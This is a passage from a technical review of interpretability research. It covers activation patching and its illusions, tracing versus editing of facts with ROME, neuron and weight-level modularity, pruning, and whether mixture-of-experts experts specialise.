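or zero if this is negative. In one experiment, they trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry a vector of activations from each step to the next. These networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue, and were right on 87.2% of trials of each kind. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, so even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37.

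In these networks, only the linear map separated the two functions. Sets of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero, whatever the block size.

### Recurrent networks that seemed to lack modules

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that share no computation. They trained some networks with the softplus activation function and others with tanh. Earlier researchers had found clusters of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

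| How the blocks were chosen | Index in softplus networks | Index in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, by how much their activity varied in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate, but not in separate neurons.

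The softplus index is slightly lower with the linear map than with the rotation, even though every rotation is also an allowed linear map. So training evidently does not always find the best map, and these scores may understate how separable the functions are.

The method failed to separate two tasks when one included the other or shared its main computation. For these pairs, the best linear map scored at most 0.05. The blocks are also incomplete modules. In the motion and colour networks, removing only the remainder reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so each task depends on something outside its own block.

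### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under subspace ablation in language models, but the language experiment described in their methods section relies on nearest-neighbour retrieval. They did not remove either subspace from a running language model and measure its behaviour, and they name this kind of test as a next step.

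The retrieval test used a model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. Training Q on examples pulled paraphrases together in one block and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words together in the other. The test then checked which sentences were nearest to new sentences in each block. If a grammatical match turns up 80% of the time in the syntax block and 8% of the time in the meaning block, the syntax score is (80 − 8)/80 = 0.9. The score for meaning works the same way.

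In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sets of neurons scored 0.00 for both syntax and meaning when only the nearest sentence counted. Rotations scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and linear maps scored 0.95 and 0.79. A linear map can therefore largely separate the two kinds of information in the model, but, as with a successful probe, this does not show that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues also point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes matches in meaning easier to find.

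### Directions that create the effect they seem to explain

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a further risk of learning a direction. The paper studies activation patching along a single direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a feed-forward layer has two perpendicular directions, x and y. The activation along x depends on the landmark in the prompt but doesn't affect later parts of the model. The activation along y does affect them, and a higher value makes "Paris" more likely, but it is always 0 on prompts of this kind. The activations (x, y) are (2, 0) for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (0, 0) for "The Colosseum is in".

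Patching the whole vector from the first prompt into the second gives (2, 0). Since y is still 0, the answer doesn't change. If an experimenter patches only the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1), because (2, 0) has a projection of √2 on v and (0, 0) has a projection of 0. This raises y from 0 to 1 and pushes the answer towards "Paris". The experimenter might conclude that the model stores the city along v, even though this layer plays no part in the model's normal answer.

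Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in feed-forward layers. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output. They found a real example in the "Mary and John" task described earlier. One direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although previous work had found that the layer contributes very little to the task.

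Makelov and colleagues found that direction with distributed alignment search. The method, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping one subspace between inputs changes the output as swapping the value of a proposed variable would. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), the accuracy score that the method maximises assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may be false in real networks. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and they also used it to find a direction in the residual stream for the same position information. Further experiments on the mechanism supported that direction's role.

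In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

In the example, the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, both vary with the landmark. Patching one raises y by 1 and patching the other lowers it by 1, so their effects cancel when the whole vector is patched. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain real representations that cancel exactly. But the counterweights described earlier show that some cancellation does occur in language models. The patch alone therefore can't show whether a direction whose effect disappears in the whole-vector patch is an artefact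 of the method or one of two real representations that cancel.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such parts, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly.

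On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the last state before the output along one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state, which at that position has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match this effect rather than to maximise its own, the learned effect fell close to it across fourteen models. The excess therefore came largely from the training objective. This fits Wu and colleagues' emphasis on training and supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a large effect is not enough to identify a direction the model uses.

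Removing a learned direction carries the same risk as patching it. In the landmark example, removing v from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), so y changes even though the model was not using x. But Saha and colleagues were less likely to find such directions in their recurrent networks, because their training objective did not directly reward a large effect on the network's output. They trained each block so that a simple readout could produce the right answers for its task.

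They also tested whether a flexible map could create a separation by itself. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The separation therefore depends on structure in the network, although these controls do not rule out some contribution from dormant directions. Saha and colleagues ran comparable controls on image models but not on language models.

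### Masks on individual weights

An older approach used individual weights, a smaller unit than the neuron. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that two functions can share a neuron but reach it through different weights. Since the weights are the numbers that do the computing, the neuron may do little more than carry signals.

One study froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or deleted each weight. Training used examples of one function and penalised the mask for keeping weights, so the surviving weights were roughly those the function needed. The final mask could not rescale a weight, since rescaling might have changed what the network computed.

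Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned addition twice, using mostly different weights for each sum, although one set of weights could in principle have performed both. When the researchers deleted every weight that the first sum needed, a feed-forward network's accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but stayed at 94% on the second. A recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on the first and stayed at 100% on the second.

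In another experiment, a network trained to add or multiply the same pair of inputs used partly different weights for the two operations. It shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks specialise but do not reuse their modules, and that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

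They also trained masks on image classifiers with one class left out. This removed weights that mattered mainly to the missing class. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, whose images also often have blue backgrounds.

These networks were much smaller than current language models, but the addition experiment raises a problem that applies to networks of any size. Whether an experimenter finds a module depends on which function they look for, and here they would find one for "the first sum" but not for "addition".

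### Academic subjects and languages

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, kept the neuron as the unit and varied how they divided behaviour. They examined 939,008 feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. One comparison used four academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the other used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

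For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over all the tokens in a domain and computed

share of domain d = average for domain d / sum of the averages for all four domains

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in each domain. No neuron had a share above 60% for any academic subject, although a linear probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. In the comparison of languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had a share above 60%.

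Averaging over all tokens makes this test harder for subject-specific neurons to pass than for language-specific ones. Chinese text differs from English in nearly every token, whereas a biology question may differ from a history question in only a few words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on almost every token but 5 on the 1% of biomedical tokens that name a disease. Its average is about 0.15 for biomedicine and 0.1 for each of the other subjects, so its biomedical share is only 33%, far below 60%, even though it responds strongly only to disease names.

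Armstrong and colleagues then selected the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain. Any two of the sets for languages and code shared at most 0.3% of their combined neurons. The overlap between sets for academic subjects was also low, at most 1.6% and mostly below 0.2%. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1%. The overlap is low partly because of the measure, since a neuron with a high share in one domain must have lower shares in the others.

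Ablation distinguishes the two comparisons better. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed each set of neurons and subtracted the effect of zeroing an equally large random set. For languages and code, they measured the damage as the increase in prediction loss. The loss in the targeted domain rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, across the four domains. An increase of 1.82 means the probability of the right token typically fell to about a sixth of its previous value. The average change in the other domains was no larger than 0.06 in any model. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter much more for their own domain than for the others.

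The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, which Armstrong and colleagues link to choosing words in those languages. Some of these neurons may help a model write Chinese without being needed to understand it.

### How flat the results for academic subjects are

Ablating the subject neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 in the targeted subject, depending on the model, and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this damage as flat, meaning that it was not concentrated in the targeted subject, and report that the ratio between the two averages never exceeded 2.4. Their figures do not fully support this description, because a ratio of 2.4 means that accuracy fell more than twice as much in the targeted subject as in the others.

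The reported ranges also contradict that maximum, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The model with the lowest average for the other subjects, 0.031, has an average of at least 0.121 for the targeted subject, so its ratio is at least 0.121/0.031, or 3.9.

Ablating the neurons for elementary science, one of the four subjects, impaired every subject, perhaps because its questions draw on common vocabulary and general knowledge. This complicates the averages. The results are consistent with weak specialisation by subject, much less distinct than specialisation by language, but they do not establish that subject-specific neurons are absent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that selecting neurons by activation may miss some that matter. Han and colleagues, who selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, found clearer differences between cognitive domains.

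### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on 150 mathematical word problems while zeroing the neurons selected for each language or for code. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
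| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Zeroing the code neurons lowered performance by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 percentage points more in the three models than zeroing random neurons did. Although the problems are written in English, the code neurons mattered more than the English neurons in all three.

With 150 problems, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so chance can't easily explain the losses from zeroing code neurons. Smaller differences are less reliable, especially because the comparison uses only one random set of neurons per model. Qwen did better with random neurons zeroed than with none zeroed, so its loss from zeroing code neurons is smaller when measured against the intact model, at 12 points.

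The result also shows how much a neuron's label depends on which other domains are tested. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 6 on code and 1 on each of the three languages. Its share for code is 6/9, or 67%, so it counts as a code neuron. If the experimenter adds mathematics as a fifth domain and the neuron's average there is 4, its share for code falls to 6/13, or 46%, and the same neuron no longer passes the threshold for code. It might respond to numbers and symbols, or to step-by-step procedures, which are common in both code and mathematics.

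Armstrong and colleagues propose that selective neurons form wherever the training data divide into groups with different tokens, and nowhere else. This fits the contrast between languages and academic subjects. But they did not vary the training data, and their measure favours differences that appear in many tokens. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models while varying how much vocabulary two domains share in the training text.

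### Model size and model family

Armstrong and colleagues also infer that larger models depend more heavily on their language neurons, because the average damage to the targeted domain rises with parameter count. But the three models come from different families, so they also differ in training data and in how they divide text into tokens. Because the loss is averaged per token, its unit is not quite the same across the models.

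The result also depends heavily on one language. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B increased the loss on Chinese by 8.58. The average increase over all four domains was 3.37, so the other three averaged only about 1.6. This is lower than the four-domain averages of the two smaller models, although a fair comparison would leave out Chinese for them too. The trend could reflect how Mistral handles Chinese more than the effect of size. Testing several sizes within one family would remove many of these differences between the models.

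### Finding groups of neurons without labels

An experimenter can also let an algorithm decide how to divide the behaviour. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this for three sizes of Qwen2.5. They recorded how strongly every neuron responded to each text in a varied collection, without telling the algorithm what the texts were about. The algorithm then sorted the neurons and the texts into K matching groups by repeatedly moving one neuron or one text to whichever group most improved

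average activation within matching groups × balance score

Without the balance score, the algorithm might put nearly everything into one group. The score is the harmonic mean of the group sizes, where a group's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. For two groups, the score is 2,500 if each has 50 neurons and 50 texts, but about 198 if one has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each.

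Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the texts that activated each group most, and named the groups from the summaries. With K = 10, one group covered algorithmic programming and another covered writing. With K = 20, several narrower groups, including code analysis and debugging, replaced the programming group, and the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

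These divisions resemble a hierarchy of skills, but the researchers choose K, and the method does not identify any one level as the model's own. The balance score also favours groups of similar size, whether or not the model uses similar numbers of neurons for different skills. The algorithm must assign each neuron to exactly one group, so it cannot show that a neuron belongs equally to two. In the two-neuron example, it could put the neurons in the same group or in separate groups, but neither choice would separate a from b.

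To evaluate the groups, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a text's category from each group's average activation. With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about 82%, compared with 79% for groups from K-means, a standard clustering method. The groups therefore carry information about what kind of text the model is processing. But this result and the groups' strong activation on matching texts don't show that a model needs its programming group to write programs. Zeroing each group and testing the other skills at several values of K, the number of groups, would show at which level, if any, the groups behave like modules.

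## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to change it

People who look for the part of a model that produces a behaviour often hope to change the behaviour by editing that part. This assumes that the part they find is also the best place to edit. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly for factual knowledge.

### Tracing and editing one fact

In an influential early study, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it uses three runs:

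1. In the clean run, give the model the normal prompt and save its activations at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, keep the noise but paste in one saved activation, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

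To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats the output matrix W of one feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

1. Compute a key k\* by averaging the activations that W receives at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different openings.
2. Search for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
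3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. Another landmark with key k then receives a fraction k\* · k of the change. This fraction is 0 if the two keys are perpendicular and rises towards 1 as they align, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

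In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one on nearly every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, it ranked the old answer higher in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, the edits work in only one direction. Editing the location the model gives for the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

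Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

This comparison used averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help show where to edit it. Suppose the tracing effect peaks at layer 5 for a third of the facts, at layer 6 for another third and at layer 7 for the rest, while editing works best at layer 6 for all of them. Both averages peak at layer 6, but choosing the layer by tracing each fact would give the wrong layer for two thirds of the facts.

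Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they calculated the share of the lost probability that tracing restored. They then edited the fact at that layer and computed

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

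where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, so edits there were slightly less successful for facts that tracing associated more strongly with that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

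ROME nearly always succeeds, which weakens this test. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods, including fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers.

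They also varied the goal of the edit. Some edits erased the true fact or strengthened it, and others made the model give the right answer even with noise on the subject, as in tracing. Across these goals and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for the edits with noise on the subject, which have little practical use. For erasure, which matters more to anyone who wants to remove knowledge from a model, tracing gave almost no help in choosing a layer.

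### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong place

One explanation is that tracing can correctly show where information passes without showing which weights to change. Tracing identifies activations that are enough to restore an answer, but, as in the Nobel example, a restored activation may only carry what earlier layers computed.

An edit can also override a fact that the model stores elsewhere. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 8 to the score of "Paris". "Paris" now scores 3 higher, although the later layers still add 5 to "Seattle". A successful edit therefore doesn't show that layer 6 held the original fact, or that the model has lost it. In many studies, researchers edit a component to confirm that they have located a behaviour, but Hase and colleagues question whether such edits add any evidence.

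A third possibility is that any of several layers could hold the fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store any fact equally well. Tracing would then find the layers that training happened to use, but an edit could work in many others. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar idea but would find it surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. They left testing it to future work.

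### Masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison in models that, like Steerling-8B, generate text by filling in masked tokens. In both main models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. They edited facts in every window of four adjacent layers and compared the success rates with the tracing effects. The rank correlation across windows was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

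The figure is low because editing in Dream kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already fallen. When many windows work almost equally well, their exact order means little. Unreliable tracing does not explain the result, since two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on zeroing feed-forward outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. Tracing pointed to a reasonable place to edit Dream, where the best window was layers 4 to 7, but it did not show how many other layers would also work.

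The correlation of 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues either, because it compares layer averages, not individual facts. Park and Jo used different sets of facts for tracing and editing. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so both curves are smooth, and two smooth curves that decline with depth will correlate strongly. The contrast between the models supports using tracing to choose a region to try, then testing directly which layers to edit. Park and Jo chose their layers by such a test.

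Tracing can also identify the wrong token to edit. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 91% at the last token.

An edit can fail even at a well-chosen location. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. Park and Jo had optimised each edit with the whole new answer masked, but LLaDA reveals an answer in steps, so it also has to complete partly revealed answers. When they included partly revealed answers in the optimisation, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73% with the same layers edited. Using more optimisation steps without the partly revealed answers raised it only to 39%.

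### Removing coding ability by pruning

Removing a whole ability usually involves far more of the model than editing one fact. The simplest method is pruning, which permanently deletes selected components. One researcher used it on OPT and Galactica, two families of language models from Meta, to remove coding while keeping other text prediction, or the reverse. For feed-forward neurons, the procedure was:

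1. Count how often each neuron is active on code and on a general collection of text.
2. Delete the neurons with the highest ratio of activity on code to activity on general text.
3. Measure how accurately the model predicts the next token in each kind of text.
4. Repeat with the pruned model, because other components may compensate for the deleted ones.

The separation score is 0% if both accuracies fall at the same rate and 100% if one ability disappears before the other starts to decline. The larger models reached about 65% to 75%, and the smaller ones about 45% to 65%. Separating Python from other code was much harder, with scores of about 20% to 35% in larger models and 0% to 20% in smaller ones.

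A score of 70% summarises the whole course of pruning, including stages at which the model is too damaged to be useful, so it does not mean that 70% of the neurons used for coding do nothing else. The datasets also limit the score, because the general text included some code and the code included comments in English. Datasets with less overlap might have shown more separation.

But a small average drop in next-token accuracy on general text could also hide a large drop in one ability, and the code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues zeroed also mattered for mathematical word problems. Low accuracy on code doesn't show that the ability is permanently lost either, since a little retraining might restore it.

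Pruning feed-forward neurons separated the abilities better than pruning attention heads or the neurons inside them. This might mean that attention serves more general functions, but the experiments used different criteria to select attention components, so the criteria could also explain the difference.

Deleting more components does not always remove more of a behaviour. In a small test on toxic comments, a researcher deleted about 2% of OPT-1.3B's feed-forward neurons and 1% of its attention neurons. The average toxicity score of the generated comments fell at first but rose again with further deletion.

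### A fault planted in one matrix

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), locating a fault led directly to a repair. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a damaged copy of itself and told it only that some values were corrupted. The undamaged model could run code on the copy's weights, test the copy on mathematical problems and read its activations, but could not train it.

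Fan and colleagues had damaged the copy by overwriting eight rows of the output matrix of the feed-forward block in layer 30 of 64. The new values were random noise with 200 times the normal spread of the matrix's weights. On 200 new problems, the copy's accuracy was 0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

The model first looked at the copy's activations, which grew sharply with depth, and guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. Edits based on that guess failed. The model then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight, ignoring signs. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in any other. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other matrices from layers 0 to 10.

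Applying all 20 changes raised accuracy to 33.0%. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had made the repair worse. When they applied only those 19, the copy remained broken.

The model had correctly identified the cause, but the way Fan and colleagues created the damage made it easy to find. Weaker noise had not broken the model, and noise strong enough to break it left weights far outside the normal range. A search for extreme values could find these weights without any understanding of how the model solves mathematical problems.

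The repair mainly reduced the noise in the eight damaged rows. It did not recover the lost weights, since the new values had no correlation with the originals. The copy could apparently do almost as well without whatever those rows had contributed. The same repair also raised the copy's average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, so the damage had disrupted the model in general, much as removing certain transistors stopped every video game in Jonas and Kording's processor. The experiment is therefore not evidence that mathematical ability resides in layer 30.

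Fan and colleagues planted the damage to guarantee a single cause that an edit could remove. Ordinary training adjusts all the parameters together and offers no such guarantee. Their other experiment, in which the model tried to improve its own undamaged weights, shows the difference. The model's main fault was that many answers ran out of tokens before they were finished. The activations for finished and unfinished answers differed most in the late layers, but edits there made the model worse. A small edit at layer 8 raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The largest gain, to 63.8%, came in a later session from changing one setting in all the linear-attention layers, which make up part of the model. As with edited facts, the success of that change does not show that the fault originated in all those layers.

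## Whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are specialists

In most transformers, researchers have to look for modules among neurons, heads and directions. Mixture-of-experts models already divide their feed-forward blocks into separate networks, called experts. Researchers disagree about whether each expert specialises in a subject such as biology or law, as the name suggests, partly because they measure specialisation in different ways.

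### How an expert layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward networks, but only a few of them process any given token. This lets a model have more parameters than it uses for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion and uses about 3 billion.

If x is the vector that reaches the layer for one token, the layer works as follows:

1. A component called the router multiplies x by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
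2. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers p_1, p_2, … that add up to 1.
3. The router selects the k experts with the highest values. The others do nothing for this token.
4. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its p.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. With E_i for the routed experts and S_j for the shared ones,

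output = sum of p_i E_i(x) over the k selected experts + sum of S_j(x) over the shared experts

Suppose there are four routed experts with values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, one shared expert, and k = 2. The output is then 0.5E_1(x) + 0.3E_2(x) + S_1(x). Some models first rescale the selected values to sum to 1, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375.

Without any correction, a router may send nearly every token to the same few experts and leave the others untrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss:

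n × (f_1P_1 + f_2P_2 + … + f_nP_n)

Here n is the number of routed experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and P_i is the average of p_i over all tokens. With four experts and k = 1, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 if the experts are used evenly, and 4 if every token goes to the first expert with a probability of 1.

Nothing in this procedure assigns experts to subjects such as biology. Training rewards accurate prediction and even use of the experts, and a router might achieve both by sending nouns to one expert and punctuation to another. The router also selects experts separately for each token at each layer, so a single sentence about photosynthesis can pass through dozens of them. As in Béna and Goodman's small networks, the parts may not have distinct functions even though the architecture separates them.

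The load-balancing loss can make experts less likely to specialise by subject. Developers often calculate it over small batches of text. If every document in a batch is about law, the loss penalises the router for sending them all to a few law experts.

### A committee that serves every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares routing across subjects in three models. OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have 64 routed experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128. The router selects six per token in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight in the other two. The researchers sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains and calculated each expert's average routing weight in each domain.

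They then took the top k experts for each domain and measured the overlap between domains as Han and colleagues did between tasks. The overlap averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With eight experts per set, this means two domains typically share seven or eight. Two random sets of eight from 128 would usually share one or none.

Within these groups, Yan Wang and colleagues identified what they call a standing committee. Its members are among the top k in more than 80% of the domains and best combine a high average rank with a stable one. Each layer's committee had one to five members, which together received between 14% and 70.5% of the layer's routing weight. The highest share went to four of the 64 routed experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This model also has two shared experts, which are meant to handle common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise.

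In a small case study, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly activated committee members in several domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many different experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while the remaining experts supply specialised knowledge.

However, they normally recorded the routing weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever their subject, and the model always chooses an option next. The same experts could dominate at that token even if the model used different ones to read a biology question and a law question.

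A second test, on web text in ten languages, supports this concern. Yan Wang and colleagues again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but often with different members. In 6 of the 14 layers they list, the committee for web text shares no members with the committee for exam questions, and the two are identical in only one layer. Concentrated routing therefore seems to be general in this model, but which experts it favours depends on the kind of text.

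The researchers also tested whether the committees matter by suppressing their routing weights in one layer at a time and rescaling the rest. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in layer 2, to 9% in layer 10 and to 3% in layer 26. The share of questions the model failed to answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. The model depends on these experts, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not remove random experts for comparison. Rescaling also gives the remaining experts more weight than usual, which could have caused some of the damage.

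### Routing follows the hidden state

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers an explanation for why different subjects share experts. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix P, so the scores of two tokens with vectors h_1 and h_2 differ by P(h_1 − h_2). If the vectors are nearly the same, the scores are too, and the tokens go to similar experts. A router can therefore separate subjects only if the model already represents them differently at that layer.

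Vectors that are far apart can also get similar scores from the router. If the vectors have two entries and the router reads only the first, for example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) get identical scores. In five models, Xi Wang and colleagues found that tokens with similar vectors always had similar scores, and that tokens with different vectors sometimes did too. These results support their abstract's claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar use of experts, but not its claim that they are necessary.

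The same relationship held for whole passages. The researchers compared 100 passages of ordinary web text with 100 of mathematics. Passages from different collections tended to have less similar vectors and to use less similar experts than passages from the same one. The researchers therefore accept that broad kinds of text differ in the experts they use, despite their paper's title.

It also explains how load balancing could remove such differences. Suppose every vector in a batch equals μ + ξ, where μ is common to the whole batch and ξ varies from token to token. If μ raises one expert's score more than the others', that expert receives too many tokens. The load-balancing loss therefore trains the router so that μ contributes equally to every expert's score and no longer affects which experts are selected. In a batch of mathematics, μ includes whatever marks the text as mathematics, so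 the router stops using the subject to select experts. Xi Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss and small scores. They suggest that it explains why some models lose all specialisation by topic when developers balance them over small batches, but they did not train models to test this.

In their other experiments, they looked for specialisation at a finer level. In one, they took solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 language models and found, for each solution, the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of its tokens. When different models solved the same problem, these sets overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap when one model solved different problems, and well below the overlap when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. Which model wrote a solution thus affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. But every solution was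 mathematical, so the experiment cannot rule out a group of experts that specialise in mathematics.

The results also depend on which tokens are studied. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was processing them. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those the model used most often on one handwritten paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially when the text also included the model's answers. An experiment that uses only prompts, as the committee study did, can miss differences that appear once the model starts generating text.

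Routing depends on a token's context as well as on the token itself. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about programming, but in later layers it went to increasingly different ones.

### Experts with narrow tasks

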